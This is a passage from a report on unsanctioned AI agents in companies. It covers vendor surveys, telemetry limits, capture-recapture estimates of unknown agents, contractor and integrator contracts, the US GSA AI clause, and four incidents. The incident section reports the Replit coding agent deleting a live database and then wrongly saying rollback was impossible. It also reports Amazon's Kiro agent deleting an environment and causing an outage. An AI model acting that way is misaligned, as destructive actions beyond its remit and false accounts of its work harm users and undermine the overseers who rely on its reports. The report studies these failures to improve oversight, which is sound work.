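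Teams in the same company may also disagree on what counts as an AI agent, and a count of agents means little unless everyone who contributes to it uses the same definition. In a survey report for the Alliance, paid for by the identity firm Aembit, Baron (2026) found that 63% of respondents agreed that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently.

The table compares the main surveys. In Okta's rows, the text in quotation marks is the wording of its questions. The other rows give each item roughly as the sponsor or the Alliance reported it.

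| Survey | Paid for by | Who answered | Date | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | High confidence in visibility into agents; discovery of previously unknown agents in the past year | 68%; 82%, with 41% more than once |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata Identity | 285 IT and security professionals | September–October 2025 | Maintaining a real-time registry or inventory of agents | 21% |
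| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | Number of unsanctioned agents | 54% said 1–100 |
| AvePoint | AvePoint | 750 people responsible for data or AI programmes | Published June 2026 | Whether unsanctioned tools are in use to create agents | 21.1% didn't know |
| Nokod | Nokod | 200 security chiefs | Published April 2026 | Share of business-built apps, agents and automations that security can see | 44% |
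| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents | Published 2026 | Share of agents not actively monitored or secured | 47% |
| Okta, executives | Okta | 292 executives | March 2026 | "How confident are you in your organization's visibility into AI tools" in use there | 90% confident |
| Okta, workers | Okta | 492 knowledge workers who use AI | March 2026 | "Have you ever used an AI tool for work WITHOUT explicit approval" by IT or security | 52% yes |
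| WitnessAI | WitnessAI | 100 C-suite leaders and 200 vice presidents, US | May–June 2026 | Full confidence in visibility into AI tools, models and agents; security has inventoried and approved all agents | 68% of C-suite, 46% of vice presidents; 18% of organisations with agents |

Every sponsor in the table sells something that a worried executive might buy. This influences which questions get asked and which results become headlines, though it doesn't make the answers false. The samples also don't represent business as a whole. AvePoint's respondents, for example, are split almost equally between healthcare, finance and government, and none work in retail or manufacturing.

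### What telemetry counts

Telemetry, the data that software collects automatically from machines or networks, doesn't depend on what a manager knows or is willing to admit. The published datasets are large, but none of them counts shadow agents.

Snyk sells security tools to software developers. Its report *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments, such as Claude, Cursor or Copilot. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the sample at nearly 9,700 environments and notes that Snyk used the data to support a product launch.

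The scan counted software installed and set up on developers' machines. An MCP server isn't itself an agent, and a coding environment may sit unused for months. The scan didn't record whether the employer had approved the software. The 50.8% would include a developer whose company requires Claude and provides an approved MCP server for its ticket system, as well as one who had installed something from an unknown website.

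Snyk drew its sample from developer environments that included early adopters of its own product for securing agents. These developers probably use more agent tools than most, and their employers may take more interest in security. The data doesn't cover low-code agents used by other staff, such as personnel managers, or vendors' agents inside office software, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents a whole company has.

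The data does show that these setups vary widely. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the scan found 4,524 unique server configurations, almost one for each of the about 4,900 developers with a server. Some configurations may differ only in small details, but a company that wanted to approve them one at a time would have many to review.

Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) describes Snyk's other dataset, which comes from scans of about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to 3,044 business customers. The scans found an agent framework (a toolkit for building agents), an MCP server or both in 33% of the customer accounts. The figure was 28.4% in the first edition of the report, which was based on just over 500 environments. Customers had to complete a particular scan to be included, and Snyk does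 not present them as a sample of all businesses. A repository may also contain code for an agent that nobody ever ran.

Snyk (2026) used this dataset to claim that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's real AI footprint, and Canale and Soulis repeat the claim. The scans found an average of 0.080 models per repository and 0.241 components of all kinds, including models, frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and supporting tools. Snyk's third is the first number divided by the second. A security team would therefore see a third of the components if it listed every model and nothing else. The figure does not measure shadow AI, because the calculation uses no data on what any security team had actually listed, and a team that already recorded its frameworks and servers would see far more than a third.

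Other datasets have similar limits. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes data from the cloud-security firm Orca on more than 1,200 organisations, including the agents they had deployed with the three largest cloud providers. The data would not include an agent on an employee's laptop. Canale and Soulis cite a study estimating that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, use coding agents. The study gives some indication of how common these tools are, but it did not examine whether employers knew about them.

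To count shadow agents, a company needs to compare the agents on its machines and accounts with the list that the people in charge had before the search. The telemetry provides an approximate record of the agents and the surveys cover the lists, but they come from different companies.

### What happened with shadow IT

Executives have misjudged the use of unapproved technology before. A review by Klotz and colleagues, cited by Canale and Soulis, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies use.

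Shadow IT arises because business units need tools sooner than the IT department can supply them, and cloud services and personal devices have made those tools easy to get. The people who adopt them usually mean no harm, but they have little reason to tell the IT department. A chief information officer sees the systems that went through the department's own processes, which exclude shadow IT, so an estimate based on those systems will tend to be low.

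Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. If staff hide that they use a chatbot, an executive who relies on what people mention in meetings will hear about only part of that use.

It is less certain that executives underestimate the number of agents by as much. Agents are cheaper to make than older shadow systems and often act under their makers' names, which should make them harder to see. But executives in 2026 have read many warnings about shadow AI, and the security chiefs in Nokod's survey already believed they were missing more than half. Some executives may now even overestimate the number. Nobody appears to have asked executives how many agents their companies had and then counted them.

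### Estimating what a search has missed

A company can make its own estimate of the number of unknown agents with **capture-recapture**, a method ecologists developed to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more and count how many carry a mark. If two-thirds of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about two-thirds of the lake's fish.

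For agents, two separate searches replace the two catches. Suppose the retailer, now a much larger company, finds 120 agents by checking its network logs for connections to model providers, and 90 by checking its billing records for payments to those providers. The security team compares the lists and finds 60 agents on both.

Of the 90 agents in the billing records, the network search had also found 60, or two-thirds. If the network search is equally good at finding agents in general, its 120 agents are two-thirds of the total:

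estimated total = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The estimate therefore implies that 30 remain unseen.

| | In the billing records | Not in the billing records |
|---|---|---|
| **In the network logs** | 60 | 60 |
| **Not in the network logs** | 30 | 30 (estimated) |

The number of agents on both lists depends partly on chance, so the estimate of 180 has a margin of error. The usual 95% range is about 160 to 200, which means about 10 to 50 unseen agents. This range accounts only for chance and assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an agent no more likely to be on the other.

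These two searches are almost certainly not independent. An agent that uses a company-paid model from an office computer is likely to appear in both sets of records, while one that runs on a developer's home computer with a personal key will probably appear in neither. Because both searches find the same easy-to-find agents, the overlap is too large. The formula divides by the overlap, so the estimate is too low.

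Suppose the retailer has 300 agents. The network search finds 120 of them, or 40%. If the searches were independent, it would also find about 40% of the 90 agents in the billing records. The overlap would then be 36, and the formula would correctly give 120 × 90 / 36 = 300. But both searches are more likely to find the easy agents, so the overlap is 60 and the formula gives 180. The two searches have found 150 different agents between them, so the company believes it has 30 left to find when it has another 150.

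The same thing happens with agents that are hard to find for reasons other than who pays for them. In tests by Canale and Soulis, about one in three scans of a computer caught an agent that ran only intermittently. An agent that runs for ten minutes at the end of each month could easily escape several kinds of search.

The estimate will be too high if the searches cover different places. If one search looks only at laptops and the other only at a low-code platform, hardly any agents can be on both lists. With an overlap of 5, the formula would give an absurd 2,160 agents. Poor matching also raises the estimate, because an agent called "refund-bot" on one list and "support script 2" on the other will look like two. The searches should cover the same period and use the same definition of an agent, and someone needs to check the matches by hand.

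The best remedy is to make one of the searches random. The retailer could pick 50 employees at random and go through with each of them everything they have built or set running. Suppose this turns up 20 agents, and 10 of them are among the 150 already known from the logs and bills. The existing lists would then seem to cover about half of all agents, and the estimated total would be 150 / 0.5 = 300. Because the employees were chosen at random, agents that are hard to see in the logs are no less likely to be in this sample.

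This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 agents. The lists could plausibly cover anywhere from 30% to 70% of all agents, which would put the total between about 210 and 500, so the earlier figure of 180 was probably too low. Interviewing more people would narrow the range, but the result is best treated as a minimum because interviews would still miss some agents. People may not mention an agent if they expect to get into trouble for it, and nobody will be there to mention the ones that former employees and outside contractors left running.

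### The missing figure

No published figure gives the rate of unknown agents in a representative sample of firms. Producing one would require drawing companies at random from a business register, recording which agents each company's leaders know about, and then searching every company in the same way. The surveys record only what people believe or have happened to find, and the telemetry covers only the customers of particular vendors. The interviews with Australian infrastructure operators turned up no agents, but they didn't include a search.

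Such a study would be difficult to do. Companies would have to give outsiders access to their laptops, logs and accounts, with a fair chance of an embarrassing result, and those that agreed might well be the ones with the least to hide. Security vendors already have much of this access to their customers' systems. They could ask each customer for a list of its agents before the first scan, then publish the difference between the list and what the scan found. This would be more useful than another survey about confidence, though it would cover only companies that had decided to buy the product.

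## What changes when an outside contractor builds the agent?

When an outside contractor builds an agent, the contractor holds much of the knowledge about it and sometimes hosts the agent itself. How much the client's executives can see depends first on what they hired the contractor to do.

### Three arrangements

Suppose the online retailer subscribes to an agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The vendor writes the code and the main instructions, runs the agent on its own servers and keeps the logs. The retailer chooses some settings and gives the agent access to its order data. The retailer's executives can check the settings, the access the agent was given and whatever activity the vendor chooses to display. They usually can't read the vendor's instructions to the model and may not know which company supplies the model.

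An integrator instead builds the agent inside the client's own systems, where the client could in principle inspect all of it. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide to these projects, assumes that the client signs its own contracts with the AI tool suppliers and that the integrator only has permission to work with the tools. Many clients like this structure because their data stays in environments they control. If the integrator brings its own accounts, the client depends on tools it has no contract for.

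The client has the least information when it hires someone to do a piece of work and that person uses agents without saying so. The retailer might pay a bookkeeping firm to reconcile its supplier accounts and receive a spreadsheet every Friday. If the bookkeeper's agent runs on the bookkeeper's machines, using files the retailer sent, it isn't a shadow AI agent in the retailer's organisation, and the bookkeeping firm may well have approved it. It becomes a shadow agent there if it signs in to the retailer's accounting system with a login the retailer issued to a person, and the logs will then show its actions as those of a bookkeeper working unusually fast.

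The table shows the usual position in each arrangement, though a contract can change most of it.

| | Agent bought as a service | Agent built by an integrator | Contractor who uses agents without saying so |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Vendor | Client's systems, often with a copy at the integrator | Contractor |
| **Prompts** | Vendor, apart from the client's own settings | Client's platform, if the integrator put them there | Contractor |
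| **Credentials** | Vendor stores tokens that the client can revoke | Client's accounts, the integrator's accounts or a mixture | Contractor, including any login the client issued |
| **Logs** | Vendor, with a partial view for the client | Client's systems, plus the model provider's records for whoever holds the account | Contractor; the client's logs show only its own login |
| **What executives can inspect** | Settings, access grants and exported logs | Everything, if the contract allows it and somebody on the staff can read it | The finished work, unless they ask for more |

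### An integrator project from scoping to handover

Suppose the retailer hires an integrator to build an agent that compares suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and delivery records. The agent approves matching invoices of up to £1,000 and sends the rest to a clerk. The finance director signs the contract and the security team reviews the design, so the agent is approved from the start. Even so, the retailer can end up with an agent that nobody there understands.

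During scoping, two consultants spend a fortnight with the accounts team. They learn, for example, that a packaging supplier's invoices never quite match the orders because its pallets vary in weight. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on agents in smaller companies, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue that a firm can buy a model but can't outsource this kind of unwritten knowledge of how its invoices and exceptions really work. The consultants' notes now contain some of that knowledge and their plans for the agent. Mayer Brown advises starting the scope of work with the redesigned business process, including which decisions the agent may make and where a human must review them. If the integrator has to deliver that description in writing, the finance director can check the agent against it.

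How the client pays also affects what it learns. Mayer Brown describes contracts in which the integrator works at the client's direction and charges for its time, and others in which it delivers a defined result for a fixed price. Paying for time leaves the client with the risk of overruns, but its staff have to direct the work, so they see much of it. A fixed price gives the integrator a reason to finish quickly and little reason to spend time explaining the prompt. Other contracts share the gains. In Mayer Brown's example, each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the client, and the integrator gets $50 of that for an agreed period. To calculate the bonus, the two sides have to agree how long the process took before and how to measure it afterwards, which gives the client performance data it might not otherwise have collected.

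During the build, the prompt starts as one paragraph, and a consultant adds a line each time a test invoice goes wrong. By launch it is three pages long and includes an instruction to accept the packaging supplier's invoices if they are within 8% of the order. Nobody writes down the reason. Two years later the supplier starts selling by the box, so its invoices should match the orders exactly, but the agent still accepts overcharges of up to 8%. An employee who finds the line won't know whether it is safe to delete.

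Contractors' accounts and logins cause a different problem. One consultant needs access to a model on Tuesday, but the retailer's purchasing department takes three weeks, so she opens an account in her own firm's name. She also connects the agent to the retailer's accounting system with her existing contractor login. If the IT department closes that login when the project ends, the agent will stop, but if it leaves the login open, she will still have access to the accounting system after she has stopped working for the retailer. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that the company can revoke. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

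The integrator may also rely on companies the retailer has never heard of. It might use a document service to read figures from scanned invoices, and that service might call another firm's model. When that firm replaces the model, the agent may start misreading handwritten totals, even though neither the retailer nor the integrator has changed anything. Mayer Brown suggests letting the integrator choose freely among tools that meet criteria agreed in advance, and requiring the client's approval for anything else. This helps only if the criteria also cover the suppliers behind each tool.

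Before launch, the retailer runs an acceptance test. Mayer Brown warns that one successful test isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and suggests measuring performance on an agreed set of cases. An agent that mishandles one invoice in 20 has a 95% chance of passing a single test and about a 36% chance of passing 20 (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the retailer needs 59 test invoices, or 299 if the agent mishandles one in 100. If the retailer processes 5,000 invoices a month, even that lower rate means about 50 mistakes. These figures hold only if the test invoices resemble the real ones, which they may not if the integrator chose them or adjusted the prompt until the agent passed. The result also applies only to the version tested.

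After launch, the integrator watches the agent for three months and fixes what breaks, so the integrator's staff are the ones who learn how the agent fails. Mayer Brown distinguishes this kind of support from an arrangement in which the client runs the agent while the integrator trains the client's staff and handles difficult cases. The client has to do more work under that arrangement but also learns more.

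On the last day, the retailer receives a user guide and slides. The finance team assumes that IT will maintain the agent, as it does other software. IT considers the agent a finance project because IT didn't choose the tools or write the rules. As a result, no employee will notice if the agent's error rate doubles. Koch and Wellbrock propose a one-page charter for every agent, similar to an agent card, that names a human owner and explains how to shut the agent down. To test the handover, the retailer could withhold the final payment until one of its own employees has changed the prompt, reversed the change, replaced a credential and switched the agent off without help.

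There don't seem to be any figures on how often handovers fail in these ways. Koch and Wellbrock's paper contains no field study, and Mayer Brown's guide is legal advice rather than a survey of completed projects.

### Which contract terms give the client knowledge

Lawyers have proposed many terms for these contracts. The main proposals discussed here come from Mayer Brown's guide and two 2025 posts by another law firm, Morgan Lewis: *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 1)* and *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*. Some terms let the client see what its agent is doing, some let the client intervene, and others only determine who pays after something goes wrong.

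| Term | What the client learns from it |
|---|---|
| Access to logs and decision traces | What the agent did and how, if somebody reads them |
| Notice of changes | That the agent may now behave differently |
| Acceptance tests | How well one version performed on one set of cases |
| Trial alongside the existing process | How the agent handles real cases before its output counts |
| Right to suspend the agent | Nothing, but the client can limit the damage |
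| Vendor's duty to step in | Nothing, unless the vendor must also report why it did |
| Liability caps and indemnities | Nothing; they divide the cost of failure |
| Handover of prompts, code and documentation at exit | How the agent works, but possibly only on the last day |

Log access is probably the most valuable of these. Mayer Brown's list includes decision traces, records of tool use, prompts, model versions and test results. The firm advises agreeing how long the integrator must keep them and in what format. Retention matters because mistakes can surface late. If a supplier disputes a January invoice in June and the integrator deletes its logs after 90 days, nobody can reconstruct why the agent approved it. Mayer Brown therefore recommends that the client keep access for a reasonable period after the contract ends. A dashboard or regular export is better than a right to request records,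 because a client that doesn't yet suspect a problem has little reason to request them.

Change notices work only if they reach someone who can judge them. Mayer Brown proposes that the client and integrator jointly manage significant changes to prompts, model versions, permissions and decision rules, and agree on who can reverse a release. For the invoice agent, someone from accounts should help manage these changes, since an IT administrator has no reason to know that the 8% figure had to do with pallets.

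The phrase "step-in rights" can mislead because it usually refers to a client's right, in an outsourcing contract, to take over a failing service. Morgan Lewis uses similar words for a vendor's obligation to step in when an agent's behaviour drifts from what the parties expected. The firm separately describes "kill-switch" rights, which let the client suspend the agent even if the vendor disagrees. A client that notices something is wrong can use a kill switch without understanding the agent, but it needs the prompts and credentials to take the agent over.

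Liability terms are likely to take up much of the negotiation because a lot of money depends on them. Mayer Brown's principle is that whoever controls a decision should bear more of the risk. But contracts often cap the integrator's liability at an amount based on its fees and exclude indirect losses. Suppose the integrator charges £150,000, its liability is capped at that amount, and the invoice agent pays out £600,000 on duplicate invoices. The retailer must recover at least £450,000 from suppliers or lose it. The principle is also hard to apply without good records, because the parties can't show who controlled a decision if they can't show who set the 8% tolerance or which model was running at the time. The client's ability to recover money therefore depends partly on the contract's terms about logs and changes.

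Owning an agent's output can also work against the client. Morgan Lewis warns that if the client owns everything the agent produces, the vendor may try to disclaim responsibility for errors in it. A retailer that had negotiated ownership of its agent's decisions would then have to deal with the consequences of any bad ones itself.

A clause that protects the integrator can also help the client learn about problems. Integrators want to be excused for missing targets when the client causes a delay, for example by failing to provide data. Mayer Brown suggests excusing them only if they promptly report the client's failure, explain its effect and investigate whether it caused the missed target. This gives the integrator a financial reason to write down what went wrong.

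The exit terms cover most of what the client needs to run the agent, including the prompts, custom code, test cases and operating instructions. Mayer Brown advises settling these terms at signing, when the client still has leverage. It would be even better if the integrator kept the materials in the client's own systems from the first week, because the client could otherwise run the agent for two years before receiving the documents that explain it.

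### Contractors who don't mention their agents

None of these terms will appear in a contract if the client doesn't know AI is involved. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied how freelancers and their clients handle this. They interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and then asked 145 clients similar questions. They also showed 100 more freelancers real clients' AI policies and asked what they thought the policies allowed.

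Most of the freelancers (79%) used AI in their work. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 said they disclosed it only when a client asked, which was the most common approach. Five disclosed it fully without being asked, and three avoided disclosing it at all. The others decided case by case or mentioned AI while stressing that they had made the final decisions themselves.

In the surveys, 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Part of the reason is that nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed clients could spot AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. Clients were less sure, rating their own ability to recognise it at 3.1 out of 5 on average. A freelancer may therefore take a client's silence as consent when the client hasn't noticed anything.

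The study covers AI use in general, much of it drafting or research with a chatbot. Freelancers on online platforms also differ from consulting firms, which have their own lawyers and policies. So the percentages don't show how many contractors conceal agents. But the reasons for staying silent would apply to agents too, and a freelancer who sees AI as an ordinary office tool may see no reason to mention that it now runs by itself.

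Because so many freelancers disclosed AI use only if asked, asking is an obvious place to start, but the question has to be specific. Freelancers generally regarded drafting an email as a minor use of AI, while clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. Freelancers also tended to think that policies against AI allowed more than the client intended, and that permissive policies allowed less. They were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Under a ban, many thought disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rule.

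Hwang and colleagues propose matching disclosure to how much AI is used, from none for proofreading to prior approval or an audit for fully automated work. For agents, the retailer could ask its bookkeeper whether any software will sign in to the retailer's systems or act on its data without a person checking each step. The question avoids the word "AI", and a contractor can answer it without deciding whether a task is major or minor.

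Deloitte Australia disclosed its use of AI in a government report only after the report had been published. Australia's employment department paid the firm about A$440,000 to review a system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It did not say that the model had caused the errors, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

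On the published facts, this wasn't a shadow agent. The corrected report describes a language model that helped with part of the analysis, and doesn't suggest that it acted unsupervised on the department's systems. It also states that the department licensed the tools and hosted them in its own Microsoft cloud account. The department may therefore have had some record of their use, but readers of the original report had no way to know the tools had been used. An outside reader exposed the problem by checking footnotes, and the contractor refunded some of the money.

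### The US government's AI clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, issued a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system they used to perform the contract. They would also have had to give 30 days' notice before making a planned material change to those systems or adding a new AI supplier. Any system that used agents would have had to summarise its intermediate steps, decision points and sources for the government.

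The draft also counted instructions and system prompts submitted on the government's behalf as government data. The government would own them, along with any configurations and workflows built for it. But the contractor had to delete all of this when the contract ended unless the government directed otherwise, so an agency that forgot to export its prompts first could have lost them.

The draft clause's scope was unclear. It would have applied to contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a phrase GSA had not explained, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) read the clause as covering contractors who merely used AI to do their work. On that reading, a consultancy in Deloitte's position would have had to tell its client about the AI tools it used within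 a month.

According to Jenner & Block, industry objected to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components, including open-source ones, the unlimited licence it gave the government, and GSA's informal way of making the rule. Disclosure was not among these main complaints, though a narrower draft would also require less disclosure.

GSA published a revision on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by 3 August. The revised clause applied only when a large language model processed government data, and it excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors. According to Jenner & Block's summary, contractors must still report modifications made to comply with foreign rules and give advance notice of new or replacement models. The summary does not mention the March requirement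 to list every AI system. The revision also let contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets.

For a time, the GSA's proposed AI contract clause treated integrators as a separate role. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes four roles in the June version, including a firm that configures a model for a particular use through system prompts, data sources and safety limits. Each role had its own duties for the main contractor to pass on. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, a contractor could instead obtain attestations from its suppliers that they had met the requirements. An attestation gives the client someone to blame if it proves false, but little information about how the agent works.

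Even specialists disagreed about what the revision said. Jenner & Block reported that GSA had dropped a rule barring models from refusing requests on the basis of a vendor's own policies, but Letson and colleagues listed that rule among the provisions that remained.

Companies remained unhappy over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those objecting to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to rules requiring "unbiased" models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but considered the duties unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights.

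GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets it use the clause as policy before formal rulemaking. The table draws on the law firms' accounts and on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contractor's internal use of AI** | Covered, on Jenner & Block's reading | Covered if government data passes through a language model, with exceptions | Not covered, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
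| **Suppliers** | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate duties for four roles, including integrators | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| **Contractor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause** | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

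GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause expressly covers agentic systems the government buys, and that GSA had scheduled it to be added to the government's main multi-supplier contracts on 6 November. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours and, according to Will, certain changes that make a model less safe or less accurate within seven days. The government may suspend a model at any time. GSA has not set dates for the formal rulemaking.

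Reactions to the final terms were more positive than those in the summer. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the terms a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. But the clause now deals mainly with AI that the government buys. It ordinarily doesn't apply if a consultancy uses its own agents to prepare a report and the government neither receives nor accesses those agents. An agency that wants to know about them must either get its contracting officer to bring them under the clause or ask the consultancy separately.

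## What harm have unwatched agents done?

Public information about four incidents from 2025 and 2026 is detailed enough to show roughly who built the AI tool, who knew about it and whose access it used. In two of them, coding agents damaged live systems, and in the other two, thieves used a company's AI tool. As far as anyone has reported, the people responsible knew about the tool in every case, so none was a shadow AI agent. Equally detailed public accounts of damage by unapproved agents are hard to find. Such agents may do little harm, or companies may rarely trace the harm back to them.

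### Two coding agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, the Replit platform's own coding agent deleted a database of executives' contact details. Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, had been working with the agent for nine days to build a web app. He had built the app entirely on Replit and kept its data there, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog.

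Software teams usually test changes on a development database, separate from the production database that holds the real data. Replit's agent was doing development work but could also reach the production database. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

The damage was smaller than it first looked. According to the agent's replies, Lemkin couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, but he later tried it and it worked, as he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Investigators should therefore be wary of relying on an agent's own description of what it did. Replit responded by automatically separating the two kinds of database, improving rollbacks and developing a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit what an agent can do but wouldn't help a company find agents it doesn't know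 about.

Amazon's incident involved Kiro, a coding agent that the company makes and uses. In December 2025, a service that shows cloud customers their spending was interrupted for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). This time the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. One of the Financial Times's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

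Amazon disputes much of this. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro, and the unnamed employees may have had their own motives. Both sides agree that the access controls were wrong, and Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

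The two explanations are also compatible. Access rules written for engineers rely partly on their caution, since few engineers would delete a working environment to fix a small fault. The company can't assume that an agent that inherits an engineer's access will be as cautious.

### Two thefts that made use of AI tools

Salesloft sells sales software, including a chat agent called Drift. Customers use OAuth tokens to connect Drift to systems such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft confirmed that intruders got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the thieves then exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August.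 The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

Drift's language model doesn't seem to have played a part in the theft, since the thieves had the agent's tokens and didn't need the agent itself. Salesforce would have received requests with permissions the customer had granted, and a customer with Drift on a complete, up-to-date list of agents could still have lost its data.

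A list of everything connected to Drift might have helped companies after the breach. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut all of Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to the security firm Field Effect. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift Email, which had given them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to review everything connected to Drift and replace the credentials. Companies without a list had to identify those connections before they could start.

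Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. The thieves had spent months getting into engineers' computers, in one case through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, which store and transfer its currency. They waited nine days, apparently unnoticed, then launched the theft from the second developer's computer.

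Binance began investigating after an internal alert about large transfers. The first five wallets lost 233.46 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, because suspending withdrawals didn't stop every kind of transfer. Binance had caught an earlier stage of the attack in June, when it replaced an infected computer and reset its user's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the user did and whom he worked with, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

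The AI tool's part in this is the least clear of the four. Reuters' account doesn't cover what the tool could do, whose permissions it used or whether it was an agent. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that Binance's report doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. The findings are also preliminary. Binance suspected that an engineer's laptop had been compromised in its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, and described the AI tool's role four days later.

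The table puts the same questions to all four incidents.

| | Replit, July 2025 | Drift, August 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who built the AI tool** | Replit | Salesloft | Amazon | Unclear; Binance calls it an internal tool |
| **Who knew of it** | Lemkin and Replit | Salesloft, and whoever connected it at each customer | The engineers using it | Presumably Binance's staff |
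| **Whose permissions it used** | Access that the platform gave the agent | Access that customers had granted to Drift | Its operator's | Unclear |
| **What failed** | Nothing kept development work away from real data | Salesloft's protection of the tokens | Access controls, and the usual approval by two people | Security of engineers' computers; the tool's own controls are unclear |
| **How the problem came to light** | Lemkin was working with the agent and found the data gone | Salesloft confirmed the breach and Google published an advisory | The service stopped working | Alert about large transfers |
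| **How long that took** | Probably not long, though the exact time is unclear | 11 days from the first known data theft, and about five months from the first intrusion | Unclear; the interruption lasted 13 hours | Nine days from the use of the AI tool |

### Would a complete list of agents have prevented the harm?

Suppose each organisation had held a complete and accurate list of its agents the day before its incident. Lemkin would have learned nothing from his, because he was using the agent himself. Nor would Amazon's engineers, who had deliberately given Kiro the job. Drift's customers could have responded faster, but the thieves already had the tokens. At Binance, a list might have prompted someone to examine the internal tool more closely, though nothing published so far suggests that the tool was hidden.

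Tighter limits on access would probably have helped more. If Replit had separated the databases earlier, the agent couldn't have deleted the real data during development work. A second engineer reviewing Kiro's plan could have objected to deleting the environment. The thieves would have had less to take if Drift's tokens had covered less data or expired sooner, although customers would have had to renew shorter-lived tokens more often. Too little is known about Binance's tool to say whether tighter limits would have helped there.

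Still, poor visibility probably contributed to the outage. Amazon's engineers knew that Kiro existed but evidently didn't know how much it could change, like the committee in the invented example that approves a refund agent without asking about its payments key. A list giving only Kiro's name and purpose wouldn't have exposed the problem, but one that also gave its actual permissions might have.

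### Harm that nobody traces to an agent

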